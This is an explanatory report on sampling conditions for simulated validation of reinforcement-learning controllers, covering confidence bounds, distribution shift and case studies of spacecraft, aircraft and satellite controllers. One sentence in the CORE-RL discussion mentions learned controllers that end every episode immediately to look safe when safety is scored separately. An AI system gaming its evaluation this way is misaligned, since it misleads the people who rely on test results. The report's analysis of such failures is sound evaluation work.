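# How operating conditions are sampled when reinforcement-learning controllers are validated in simulation

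## What a success rate from simulated runs measures

A controller is a rule that turns sensor readings into commands for motors, flaps, thrusters or other actuators. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds this rule, or policy, by trial and error. It runs a candidate rule in a simulator, scores the outcome with a reward function, and adjusts the rule to score higher. Before engineers put the controller on a real machine, they usually validate it in simulation too. They freeze the rule, run it many times under randomly drawn conditions, and report the share of runs that succeed. This success rate depends on both the controller and how the engineers drew the conditions.

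### Controller, simulator and sensors

Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, trained controllers for a spacecraft that falls from 93 km to 10 km altitude and slows from 7,378 m/s to roughly 150 m/s. The controller must keep the angle of attack and the bank angle close to commanded values and the sideslip close to zero. Fourteen times a second, it receives estimates of these angles, the rotation rates and flight data such as the air pressure on the vehicle, and it returns settings for two tail flaps and a yaw thruster. The simulator calculates the resulting forces, advances the vehicle's motion in steps of 1/140 of a second, adds actuator and sensor lags, and delivers the next readings. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command changes the readings on which the next command depends. An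 error can die out over successive commands or grow until the vehicle tumbles, and it is hard to tell which will happen from single commands.

The conventional controller for this vehicle is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which corrects in proportion to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Engineers chose its settings at 21 points along the planned trajectory, using a simplified linear model at each point, and the controller interpolates between them. Reinforcement learning replaces this controller with a neural network. The engineers write the reward, here close tracking minus a penalty for control effort, and the algorithm sets the network's weights. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) estimates that each controller needs thousands to millions of simulations. It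 treats how faithful the simulator must be as an open research question, since a more faithful simulator also runs more slowly.

Nobody can work out how a trained network will behave by inspecting its weights. Fabisch and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove stability formally over the whole state space and range of vehicle parameters. In their experiments, controllers trained from one constant starting attitude beat the PID controller from that attitude but generalised badly to others. The researchers could not vouch for stability even close to the training condition without testing it explicitly. A buyer may also have no access to the weights for commercial reasons. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, consider a buyer who receives a controller from a vendor as a sealed program or a remote service and sees only its inputs and outputs.

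Both situations still involve the rollout, which is one simulated run of the fixed controller from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit.

### The success rate as an average

A rollout's operating condition, x, is everything that the engineers draw for it: the starting state, the physical parameters of the machine, disturbances, actuator errors and sensor noise. For example, Fabisch and colleagues vary eight physical parameters: the vehicle's mass (1,312 to 1,968 kg), three factors of 0.9 to 1.1 on its moments of inertia, three numbers that specify a tilt of its principal axes by up to 10 degrees, and the bandwidth of the flap actuators (12 to 30 rad/s), which sets how quickly the flaps follow a command. A controller's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which it must work. The test distribution, P, is the probability distribution from which the engineers draw conditions.

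Let f(x) be the chance that the controller fails under condition x. If x fixes every detail of the run, f(x) is either 0 or 1; if x leaves something open, such as the exact noise on each reading, it can lie in between. The failure probability is the average of f over the test distribution:

failure probability under P = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx, where p is the density of P.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) defines the risk of a learned controller in this way, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) similarly treats a robot's performance as its mean score over a distribution of environments. The success rate observed in a finite number of sampled runs estimates one minus this risk.

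The controller affects only f in the formula, and the test design affects only p, so an engineer can raise or lower the success rate without changing the controller. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, it is 90.7%. Wiesbrock concludes that test cases have to be representative of the operational design domain (the automated-driving term for what this report calls the operating envelope) as well as complete.

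Success rates for the re-entry vehicle's controllers also depend on how conditions are sampled. Fabisch and colleagues tested the controllers under 100 conditions drawn uniformly from their ranges. The PID controller followed the trajectory to the end in 79% of them, hybrids of PID and learned control in 93 to 94%, and three purely learned controllers in 98, 99 and 100%. The PID controller failed most often with slow flaps and with strongly tilted axes. In a separate sweep, its performance dropped sharply below a flap bandwidth of 14 rad/s, and a uniform draw between 12 and 30 rad/s falls below 14 one time in nine. If the range had started at 14, the PID controller would very likely have scored higher with the same settings. The design bandwidth is 30, the top of the range, so practically every test condition had slower flaps than the vehicle should have. Testing with slower flaps is a reasonable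 way to look for weakness, but 79% is not an estimate of how often the PID controller would succeed in flight, because that depends on how often real flaps are that slow.

### How much a number of runs can establish

If the engineers draw each condition independently from the same P, the number of failures in n rollouts follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. They can then compute a confidence interval for the failure probability from n and the number of failures. The calculation does not depend on the simulator's complexity or the number of varied parameters.

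For success rates near one half, the usual approximation to the 95% confidence interval is r ± 1.96·√(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed rate and n is the number of episodes. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, gives the resulting margins as about 30 percentage points with 10 episodes and about 10 points with 100. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also gives 100 rollouts for a ten-point margin. Comparing two controllers takes more trials. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per controller, at the customary 5% significance level and 80% power.

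The approximation breaks down when success rates are close to 100%, as they should be for controllers considered for real use. For ten successes in ten runs, it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, a corrected formula, works better in this range. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates it for ten trials, where ten successes give 72 to 100%. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) tests an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and uses the same formula for 30 randomised episodes, for which a perfect record would give 89 to 100%. For the 100 re-entry conditions, the formula gives 70 to 86% for the PID controller and 93 to 99% for the weakest of the three purely learned controllers. The difference between these two is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the three learned controllers could be.

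Wilson's interval is still an approximation, and its true coverage can fall below the stated 95%. GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson limit because it avoids this problem, though it is somewhat conservative. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) derive the equivalent one-sided bound in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. If k of n rollouts failed, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the largest failure probability q for which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in n rollouts is at least 5%.

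With zero failures the calculation fits on one line. A controller with failure probability q passes n independent rollouts with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n once n is larger than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Rollouts, none failed | Upper limit on the failure probability (95%) | 3/n |
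|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% |

A thousand runs without a failure are thus compatible with a controller that fails three times in a thousand. One failure raises the upper limit to about 0.47%, and five raise it to about 1.05%. A two-sided 95% interval splits its 5% between the two ends and gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n for zero failures, so published limits can differ slightly for the same data. The confidence level means that an engineer who computes such limits for many controllers will set at most 5% of them below the controller's true failure rate.

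GS and colleagues use the upper limit on the failure probability as the basis for an acceptance rule. The buyer sets a tolerable failure probability in advance and accepts the controller only if the upper limit is at or below it. At 95% confidence, a tolerance of 5% requires at least 59 rollouts even if none fails, and a tolerance of 0.1% requires at least 2,995.

The calculation assumes that the draws are independent. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, and GS and colleagues reset the simulation and redraw every random quantity for each episode. But reusing conditions across rollouts can easily break independence. A team that runs 1,000 rollouts with wind from only 20 recordings has sampled the wind only 20 times. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes a similar point about robot hands, that support for a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, however many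 times the hand grasps each one.

### When deployment conditions differ from the test

The 0.3% limit on the failure rate after 1,000 clean runs holds for conditions drawn from P. Conditions in real use have their own distribution, the deployment distribution, which engineers usually know only in part. *Physical AI* notes that such statistical bounds do not establish robustness to a shift in the distribution. How far the failure rate in real use can exceed the limit depends on how the deployment distribution differs from P.

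Take first a deployment distribution that reaches beyond the test. Suppose that 5% of deployment conditions lie outside the tested range, and that the conditions inside it follow the test distribution exactly. The clean test limits failures inside the range to 0.299%. Outside the range there is no evidence at all, so the controller might fail every time. The most that the test allows is therefore

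0.95 × 0.299% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.3%.

This is a ceiling on the failure rate, not a forecast, since the controller may work well outside the tested range. Even a million clean runs inside the range would lower the ceiling only to 5.0003%, because almost all of it comes from the 5% outside. Only tests outside the range, or a physical argument about what happens there, can reduce it much further. The 5% is also an assumption, and a team that does not know how often its machine will leave the tested range cannot calculate the ceiling.

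The two distributions may instead have the same support, meaning that they can produce the same conditions, but with different frequencies. Write d for the density of deployment conditions and p for the density of test conditions. The failure probability in deployment is

∫ f(x) d(x) dx = ∫ f(x) · [d(x)/p(x)] · p(x) dx.

If the ratio d(x)/p(x) never exceeds some number M, the right-hand side is at most M times the failure probability under P. Uesato and colleagues use a similar ratio as a weight in importance sampling, where the tester draws difficult conditions more often and reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased.

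Suppose a controller completes 1,000 runs without a failure, with the flap actuators' bandwidth drawn uniformly between 12 and 30 rad/s, but wear puts the bandwidth between 12 and 14 rad/s on half of all flights in service. Only one ninth of the test draws fell in that range, so it is 4.5 times as common in service as in the test (0.5 divided by 1/9). The upper limit on the failure probability therefore rises from 0.3% to about 1.35%. A smaller figure would not be safe to state, because all the failures might occur between 12 and 14 rad/s.

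The bound is of limited use when many variables differ, because ratios multiply across independent variables. If the ratio is at most 1.5 in each of eight variables, the combined ratio can reach 25.6, which raises 0.3% to almost 8%. Vincent and colleagues derive other forms of bounds under distribution shift. The bound is least useful where p is close to zero and d is not, because M then becomes enormous, which in practice is the same as leaving the range.

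### Uniform draws, Gaussian draws and grids

Test designers mostly choose among a few standard ways of filling the envelope, and each comes with habits that the success rate inherits.

A uniform distribution makes extreme values in a range as likely as moderate ones. It suits a parameter when engineers know its limits but not how often each value occurs. The success rate then depends mostly on the chosen limits, and the effect of narrowing them is easy to underestimate when several parameters vary. Testing the central 80% of one range leaves out 20% of it, but doing the same for eight ranges leaves out 83.2% of their combined volume, because all eight variables fall within the tested limits in only 0.8^8, or 16.8%, of it.

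Volume is only one measure of a test's coverage. If the eight variables actually follow independent Gaussian distributions, and each full range extends three standard deviations either side of the mean, the same 16.8% of the volume contains about 90% of the conditions that occur.

Gaussian distributions suit quantities that are the sum of many small influences, such as sensor noise, and they concentrate the runs near the nominal value. A Gaussian variable lies more than three standard deviations from its mean about once in 370 draws, and two independent ones both do about once in 137,000. A campaign of 10,000 rollouts has roughly a 7% chance of including such a pair, so the success rate will barely drop even if the controller always fails when, for example, a large sensor error coincides with a large actuator error. If engineers instead draw the same two variables uniformly from within four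 standard deviations of the mean, both lie beyond three in one rollout in sixteen.

Uniform draws are not always the better choice. If the Gaussian accurately describes deployment, those double extremes are as rare as it implies, and the Gaussian test estimates the deployment failure rate directly. The uniform test will overstate or understate that rate, depending on where the failures lie. The risk is that the Gaussian's tails are wrong, because engineers extrapolate them from measurements that contain few or no extreme values. For one variable, the density ratio between a Gaussian cut off at three standard deviations and a uniform distribution over the same interval shows how uneven the consequences of a mismatch are. A team that tests uniformly and meets Gaussian conditions has to multiply its upper limit on the failure rate by 2.4 at most. In the reverse case the factor is 37.5, which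 raises a limit of 0.3% to more than 11%.

A grid fixes the test values in advance. It guarantees that the test includes the corners of the operating envelope, and it makes a failure easy to locate and repeat. The number of runs grows quickly, however: five values for each of eight variables make 390,625 combinations. To save runs, testers often vary one quantity at a time, as Fabisch and colleagues did in their first robustness sweeps over the inertia, the starting attitude and the flap bandwidth. Such sweeps miss failures that occur only when two quantities deviate at once. Even a full grid can miss a narrow failure region between two grid points, and repeating the same grid will not reveal it. The share of grid points passed is not a probability unless the testers weight each point by how often conditions near it occur. The binomial interval does not apply to deterministic runs at chosen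 grid points, because it requires random draws.

Mixed designs combine a grid with random sampling. GS and colleagues lay a grid over the intensities of observation noise and action noise, then run many episodes at each grid point with random starting states and random noise. They compute a separate Clopper–Pearson limit for each point, and the points that meet the target form a map of where the controller is fit for use. With 100 points and 90% confidence at each, up to ten of the limits can be expected to be wrong, unless the tester requires higher confidence at every point.

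### Four ways to miss a failure

A controller with a serious weakness can still pass its test for several reasons, and each reason needs a different remedy.

**Too few draws** can leave a failure undetected even when the test distribution includes the conditions that cause it. If those conditions have probability 0.1% under P, a test of 1,000 rollouts misses all of them with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Uesato and colleagues note that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes; by the zero-failure formula, 95% confidence takes about three times that. More runs do help with this problem, and so does importance sampling if the tester has some idea which conditions are likely to cause failure. This is also the only one of the four problems that the confidence interval accounts for.

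If the sampling ranges are too narrow, the sampling distribution P may never produce the conditions in which a controller performs poorly. Fabisch and colleagues found a weakness in their first learned controllers when they varied the starting attitude by up to 10 degrees per angle from the one used in training. If they had tested only from the training attitude, they would have seen the controllers outperform the PID controller and missed the weakness, no matter how many runs they added.

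A variable held constant in every run is the extreme case of a narrow range, but it is harder to notice because it does not appear in the list of ranges. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, Sayyed and Sinha (2026) tested an F-18 controller, part learned and part conventional, in 1,000 simulated runs. They drew six starting values uniformly: airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip and three rotation rates. The final angle of attack clustered within half a degree of its target, well inside the two-degree tolerance. If no run ended outside the tolerance, the failure probability is below 0.3% for starting states drawn this way. Sayyed and Sinha point out that the test is an empirical check over starting conditions and does not examine model uncertainty, aerodynamic parameters or disturbances. They had varied the mass, aerodynamic coefficients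 and wind during training, a method called domain randomisation, but the 1,000 runs do not measure how well the controller learned to handle those variations.

Even when a simulation samples a condition that makes the controller fail, the run counts as a success if the pass criterion doesn't check for that failure. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026) trained a controller to turn a satellite to a new orientation without pointing its telescope into a forbidden cone of sky, as one would protect a camera from the Sun. In 10,000 simulated turns, 0.32% failed to settle on the target and 2.66% entered the forbidden cone. Counting every turn that settled as a success would have given a success rate of 99.68% and missed most of the failures. Also requiring the telescope to stay out of the cone lowered the rate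 to about 97%.

Yang and Ben-Larbi then added a safety filter, a separate program that overrides any command that would carry the telescope into the cone. None of the 10,000 turns violated the constraint, and 0.22% failed to settle. A more cautious filter setting also produced no violations, but 0.70% of turns failed to settle. Reporting only violations would have hidden this difference. The published mean settling times also exclude the runs that never settled. This test, too, kept the satellite's moment of inertia at its training value, and it included no disturbances, so the result supports a violation rate below 0.03% only for an undisturbed satellite with exactly that inertia.

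GS and colleagues guard against overly lenient criteria by counting a rollout as failed if the controller misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. This rule is meant to catch controllers that end every episode immediately, which commit no safety violations and so look safe when safety is scored separately.

Researchers should record the success criterion, whatever it is, before the first run. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends a protocol for robot trials in which researchers do this and report counts instead of percentages. A review of robot learning cited in *Physical AI* found that papers inadequately report trial counts, initial conditions and success criteria. A reader who has only the percentage cannot compute the interval or tell which P the percentage belongs to.

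## A Mars lander: choosing the range of starting states

A controller that flies one phase of a mission starts in whatever state the previous phase ends in. When engineers validate that controller separately, they have to choose the starting states themselves. In an early example from spaceflight, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Planetary Powered Descent and Landing*, Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2018) trained a neural network to land a spacecraft on Mars by commanding its engines directly. They knew of no earlier published work that had done this for a planetary landing with both position and rotation simulated.

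The network takes over for powered descent, the last phase of the landing, in which the lander brakes with its engines. The radar altimeters are practically unusable until the lander drops its heat shield, so its position is uncertain by several kilometres when the network takes over. Touchdown typically follows within a minute. Every 0.2 seconds, the network receives an estimate of the lander's state and sets the thrust of each of four engines to between 1,000 and 5,000 N. The simulated lander has a mass of 2,000 kg including fuel. A good landing ends within 5 m of the target at less than 2 m/s, with pitch and roll below 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and rotation below 0.2 radians per second.

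### The ranges and the reason for them

Gaudet and colleagues drew the starting state of each training episode uniformly from fixed ranges. They used the same ranges for their main test, then tested the controller on two larger areas. Downrange means along the direction of flight, and crossrange means to the side. A negative downrange velocity carries the lander towards the target.

| At the start of powered descent | Training and main test | 9 km² test | 12 km² test |
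|---|---|---|---|
| Downrange position | 0 to 2,000 m | 0 to 3,000 m | 0 to 4,000 m |
| Crossrange position | −1,000 to 1,000 m | −1,500 to 1,500 m | −1,500 to 1,500 m |
| Altitude | 2,300 to 2,400 m | 2,400 to 2,500 m | 2,900 to 3,100 m |
| Downrange velocity | −70 to −10 m/s | same | same |
| Crossrange velocity | −30 to 30 m/s | same | same |
| Vertical velocity | −90 to −70 m/s | same | same |
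| Fuel used, mean (maximum) | 291 kg (352 kg) | 308 kg (412 kg) | 340 kg (468 kg) |

In training, the lander started with a pitch angle between 22.5 and 56.25 degrees and a roll angle within 22.5 degrees of level. It was barely rotating at the start, with pitch and roll rates of at most 0.01 radians per second (0.6 degrees per second) and no yaw rate.

The researchers describe these ranges as a reduced set, which they chose to shorten the simulations so that they could try different approaches faster. That is a sensible reason in research on a training method, but it is unrelated to where a parachute would release a real lander. The training area measures 2 km by 2 km, while the researchers put the uncertainty in the lander's position at hand-over at several kilometres in each direction. NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, their benchmark for landing accuracy, had an expected landing ellipse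 of 19 km by 7 km.

In the researchers' experience, solutions that work over a limited range of starting states often fail when the range grows. They also criticise a popular lunar-landing exercise for reinforcement learning because the sideways spread of its starting states is only three times the width of the landing site.

### What 10,000 runs on the training ranges established

For the main test, Gaudet and colleagues simulated 10,000 landings. In each one, they drew the starting mass from within 5% of its nominal value. They also added a disturbance force consisting of a constant bias, drawn uniformly between −100 and 100 N at the start of the episode, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100 N.

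The noise and the constant bias have similar sizes but very different effects. If the simulator redraws the noise every 0.2 seconds, the pushes largely cancel, and their average over a 50-second descent has a standard deviation of only about 6 N. A constant force of 100 N would accelerate a 2,000 kg lander by 0.05 m/s² and carry it about 60 m off course in 50 seconds if the controller did not respond. The bias is therefore the harder part of the test, and its limit matters more. The researchers roughly estimate that a 100 m/s wind would push the lander with 162 N, and they consider it reasonable to expect a lander to cope with that. Since wind force grows with the square of wind speed, the largest bias along any one axis, 100 N, corresponds to a steady wind of about 79 m/s.

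The lander touched down on average 0.4 m from the target downrange and 0.1 m crossrange, with a standard deviation of 0.7 m in each direction. Its mean vertical speed was 0.93 m/s and its highest was 1.32 m/s. Pitch and roll stayed within 0.06 radians and rotation within about 0.1 radians per second, both well inside the limits. The largest crossrange error was 5.2 m, so at least one landing exceeded the 5 m limit. We can't tell from the published extremes how many others did, because a landing 4 m off in both directions would also be too far from the target, at 5.7 m.

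These runs are good evidence that the controller learned its task. They draw starting states from the same continuous ranges as training, so the controller is tested on states it has not seen. The test also measures something different from the training score. During training, the algorithm randomly varies the engine commands to discover better ones, and at the end of training this variation still had a standard deviation of about 4% of maximum thrust. The reward is also only a proxy for a good landing. It combines a bonus for landing within the limits with penalties for fuel use and for straying from a target velocity at each step, so a controller could earn a respectable reward and still land badly.

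The test gives no evidence of how the controller would handle a worse hand-over. If the parachute opened late, for example, the lander might start powered descent at 120 m/s instead of 70 to 90 m/s. At full thrust, the four engines can slow a 2,000 kg lander by about 6.3 m/s each second after overcoming Martian gravity, so a lander falling straight down could stop within about 1,150 m. It has 2,300 m available, so the landing is physically possible. But the controller was never trained or tested at that speed, and it might brake too late or tip over.

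### Tests outside the training ranges

In another experiment, Gaudet and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in which the landing site moved 800 m downrange and 800 m crossrange when the lander reached an altitude of 1,500 m. Average fuel consumption rose by 30 kg, and they found no other effect on performance. This bears on how the controller copes with a worse start, because the divert acts like a bad hand-over in the middle of the descent. It suddenly puts the lander about 1,130 m from where it should be, with less height left to correct the error.

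They also ran 20,000 episodes over the larger starting areas. In the 9 km² test, fewer than half of the starting positions lay above the training area, and almost all altitudes were higher than in training. The landing statistics were similar to the main test's, but the lander used more fuel.

The controller's design helps explain this result, because the network does not receive the lander's horizontal position. A fixed formula converts the position into a target velocity, which points at a spot 15 m above the landing site and shrinks as the lander approaches. The network receives the difference between actual and target velocity, along with the altitude, the estimated time to go, the attitude and the rotation rates. A start 3 km away can therefore give the network much the same inputs as one 2 km away. This is some reason to trust the controller at larger horizontal distances, but it does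 not apply to faster rotation or an unusual attitude, which the network receives directly. The wider tests left the velocity ranges unchanged, and the published changes concern only the starting position.

For the 12 km² area, the researchers had to raise the starting altitude to about 3,000 m to get satisfactory performance. This indicates a rough limit for the controller: starts up to 4 km away are too demanding at the original altitude. A mission planner needs to know that limit, and a success rate from the adjusted range would not show it.

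Raz, Nolan and colleagues, in *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, deliberately looked for such limits. They trained a controller to bring an unpowered high-speed vehicle down from about 30 km to 3 km in an emergency. The starting altitudes in training followed a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 5 km. In one test they widened this to 8 km and also increased the spread of starting speeds and flight-path angles. The controller tolerated variations of up to 20% in speed and 10% in flight-path angle, but it completed every mission only when the altitude varied by no more than 5%, or 1.5 km. About three quarters of the training episodes had started more than 1.5 km from 30 km. The controller was unreliable at altitudes well inside its training range, so a training range does not show where a controller works.

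Raz and colleagues consider the usual tests of learned controllers valid and necessary, but not enough to show how well a controller performs at or beyond the boundary of its training conditions. They sampled 50 starting states, which was enough to expose a marked weakness at high altitude but too few to establish a low failure rate elsewhere.

### How a conventional lunar lander was tested

The same hand-over problem arises with conventional spacecraft controllers, and engineers have long used random simulation to deal with it. *Overview of Guidance, Navigation and Control System of the TeamIndus lunar lander* (Vatsal, Barath and colleagues, 2019) describes 5,000 simulated descents of a lander that the private Indian company TeamIndus designed for the Moon. The descent begins about 800 km from the landing site, at an altitude of 12.6 km and a speed of 1.7 km/s. The lander first follows a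 thrust and attitude profile computed on the ground, then switches to a guidance formula that corrects the accumulated errors.

The engineers varied five groups of quantities:

- the true starting position and velocity, with Gaussian errors
- the starting attitude and rotation rates, with uniform errors
- the starting mass, between the lowest and highest values possible on arrival
- the placement and alignment of the inertial sensors and the laser altimeter
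- the thrust and propellant mixture of the main engine and the small thrusters

Most of these correspond to an event earlier in the mission or during assembly. The starting mass depends on how much propellant the earlier manoeuvres burned. The starting position and velocity come from tracking the spacecraft from Earth, and the tracking calculation also produces an error estimate. In a sample calculation, Vatsal and colleagues obtained standard deviations of 160 m along the orbit, 35 m across it and 7.5 m in height. They do not state whether they used these figures to set the widths in the 5,000 runs, but a team could use such figures directly.

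The paper also doesn't explain why the distributions have different shapes, though the physics suggests a reason. A tracking error combines many small measurement errors, so its distribution tends towards a Gaussian. At least while the spacecraft coasts, the thrusters fire only when the attitude error reaches the edge of a permitted band. Between firings the spacecraft drifts across the band, so the error is about equally likely to take any value within it.

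A Gaussian also has no sharp edge, whereas the Mars lander's ranges stop dead at their limits: no run can start at 2,001 m.

The pass criteria also differ. Vatsal and colleagues set limits on touchdown speed, rotation and distance from the landing site, and on altitude and remaining propellant at the end of the approach phase. A run that meets all of them has reached the end of that phase in a state the simulation produced, with errors inherited from the braking phase. Engineers who simulate the earlier phases therefore do not have to guess the spread of starting states for the last part of the descent. A propellant limit would matter for the Mars lander too. Its landing limits do not include fuel, yet its highest consumption rose from 352 kg in the main test to 468 kg over the largest area. With 400 kg on board, some of the landings over that area would have ended in a crash.

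### NASA's rule for the number of runs

NASA sets the number of runs according to the requirement the vehicle must meet. For launch vehicles, a Monte Carlo simulation (many runs under randomly drawn conditions) typically has to show that the vehicle meets a target in at least a stated percentage of cases, with 10% consumer risk. Consumer risk is the chance of accepting a vehicle that falls short of that percentage, because the sampled runs happened to go well.

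The agency published a 113-page technical paper by Hanson and Beard, *Applying Monte Carlo simulation to launch vehicle design and requirements analysis* (2010). In a conference paper that year, they introduce guidance and control engineers to order statistics. With this method, an engineer sorts the results of all runs and takes a limit from the most extreme ones, without assuming they follow a particular distribution.

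Suppose a lander must touch down within 5 m of its target in 99.73% of cases. Under the zero-failure formula from the previous section, a team can claim compliance at 90% confidence after 852 runs without a miss. If one run misses, the team needs about 1,440 runs in total, and if two miss, it needs about 1,970.

Hanson and Beard also discuss when engineers should fit a distribution to the results instead of counting failures. The Mars lander shows how a careless fit can mislead. Its crossrange miss of 5.2 m lies about seven standard deviations from the mean, given a standard deviation of 0.7 m, and a Gaussian would practically never produce such a value in 10,000 runs. An engineer who extrapolated from the mean and standard deviation would have concluded that the lander never misses. Counting failures avoids this mistake, but the count has to be published. To meet a 99.9% requirement at 10%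 consumer risk, the Mars controller could have missed in at most five of its 10,000 runs, and the published statistics do not show whether it stayed within that limit.

Consumer risk, like any confidence level, accounts only for the chance error of random sampling. Engineers have to justify the dispersions separately, from measurements, hardware tolerances or simulations of earlier phases. In *Learning About Ares I from Monte Carlo Simulation*, Hanson and Hall therefore treat choosing which simulations to run and which parameters to vary as a separate process for NASA's Ares I launch vehicle.

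### A 2026 aircraft controller

Eight years after the Mars study, Sayyed and Sinha tested their F-18 controller in a similar way. The 1,000 runs started from airspeeds of 100 to 1,500 ft/s (30 to 457 m/s), angles of attack of −10 to 60 degrees and sideslip angles of up to 15 degrees either way. Roll rates reached 120 degrees per second, pitch rates 60 and yaw rates 30. The researchers took these limits from the table they had used to start training episodes, so the test and training ranges match. The test was narrower than training in its target angle of attack, which was 20 degrees in every run but had ranged from about −5 to 39 degrees in training.

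The ranges are much broader for an aircraft than the Mars lander's were for a spacecraft, and they include violent motion that a pilot would meet only after losing control. Sayyed and Sinha describe the starting states as random states in the flight envelope. They do not derive them from accident records or flight data, so the frequencies come from the uniform draw, which puts about 7% of the runs below 200 ft/s and half of them above 800 ft/s. Aerodynamic forces grow with the square of the speed, so the same rudder deflection can have 225 times as much effect at the top of the range as at the bottom. A success rate over the whole range therefore averages very different control problems, in proportions that no one has compared with those in actual upsets.

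The researchers plot the band between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the trajectories. This band leaves out 100 of the 1,000 runs at any moment, although they describe it as capturing the most extreme starting conditions. The histograms of final errors are more informative because they include every run. The average error in angle of attack was −0.21 degrees, and the errors in sideslip and bank angle were close to zero.

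In a separate demonstration, Sayyed and Sinha let the simulated aircraft spin for 30 seconds before the controller took over. The recovery therefore started from a state that the spin had produced, with speed, attitude and rotation rates consistent with one another. Starting recoveries from many different spins would give a test distribution that comes from the aircraft's own motion, much as the TeamIndus simulation carries errors from one phase of the descent into the next.

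## A satellite attitude controller: setting sensor noise and model error from measurements

Engineers can measure a sensor's errors before launch, so the error ranges assumed in simulation are easier to justify than the starting states of a landing. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) measured these errors for a neural network that controls a small satellite's attitude, the direction in which it points. On 30 October 2025 the network turned the satellite InnoCube in orbit, which the researchers describe as the first successful in-orbit test of an AI-based attitude controller. The satellite sent back data from this test and later ones, so researchers can check the assumed ranges against real conditions.

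The University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin built InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that launched in January 2025 and orbits at an altitude of about 520 km. Three reaction wheels turn it. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite rotates in the other. It also has magnetorquers, coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field with a much weaker force. Once a second, the network receives the attitude error, rotation rates, wheel speeds and magnetic field from the current and previous second, along with its last wheel command. It returns a torque for each wheel.

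### From a vacuum chamber to a noise distribution

A gyroscope on a chip measures the rotation rates, and its readings drift with temperature. Djebko and colleagues modeled its errors in six steps and did the same for the magnetometer.

1. They put the satellite's engineering model, a copy that stays on the ground, into a vacuum chamber and cooled it. The cooling equipment vibrates and disturbs the magnetometer, so they switched it off, along with the pumps, before recording. The copy then warmed up to about 30 °C by itself.
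2. From five such experiments they kept only the readings taken between −3.55 and 15.6 °C, the temperature range in orbit.
3. They cut the recordings into 60-second segments, each representing one manoeuvre, and assumed that the sensor's bias stays nearly constant within a segment.
4. They took the average of each segment as its bias and calculated the standard deviation of these averages. Because the copy had spent more time near room temperature, they weighted the segments to give each temperature its due share.
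5. They subtracted each segment's average from its readings. The standard deviation of what remained gave the white noise, the part of the error that changes from one reading to the next.
6. They multiplied both standard deviations by 1.2.

In the simulator, a sensor reading is the true value plus a bias plus white noise. The simulator draws the bias once per episode and the noise at every step, both from Gaussian distributions centred on zero.

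| Gyroscope axis | Bias, standard deviation | White noise, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.020 °/s | 0.014 °/s |
| y | 0.014 °/s | 0.011 °/s |
| z | 0.098 °/s | 0.011 °/s |

An early version of the paper gave these numbers in radians per second, which would make the errors 57 times larger. Degrees per second fit the noise figure of 0.008 °/s in the satellite's specifications.

The factor of 1.2 matters most for large errors. Biases at least three measured standard deviations from zero occur in 1.2% of episodes instead of 0.27%, because three measured standard deviations equal only 2.5 of the widened ones. The temperature cut in the second step also matters, because the researchers deliberately left the temperature drift in the bias. If the satellite ran warmer in orbit than they expected, the distribution could be too narrow even with the extra 20%.

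Djebko and colleagues used this model for training, but a tester could draw sensor errors from it in the same way for validation runs.

### Why the bias and the noise need separate draws

Noise largely cancels over time, but a constant bias accumulates, as with the forces on the Mars lander. If the satellite estimates its attitude by summing gyroscope readings once a second, a z-axis bias of one standard deviation causes an error of 9.8 degrees after 100 seconds, while white noise typically causes an error of 0.1 degrees. A simulator that redrew the bias at every step would produce individual readings with the same spread, but the typical error after 100 seconds would be 1 degree instead of 9.8, making the test too easy.

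Noise and bias also affect the controller differently. Djebko and colleagues give the network two consecutive states so that it can infer the satellite's motion from the change between them. A constant bias cancels out of that change, while independent noise in the two readings makes the change √2 times as uncertain as a single reading. Noise therefore tests whether the controller overreacts to small jumps, and bias tests whether it can cope with a reading that is consistently wrong. If the gyroscope is biased, a controller that brings the measured rotation to zero leaves the satellite slowly turning. When the attitude estimate comes from the same gyroscope, the controller cannot detect the bias by comparing the estimate with the measured rotation rates, because the two agree however large the bias is.

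### The other ranges

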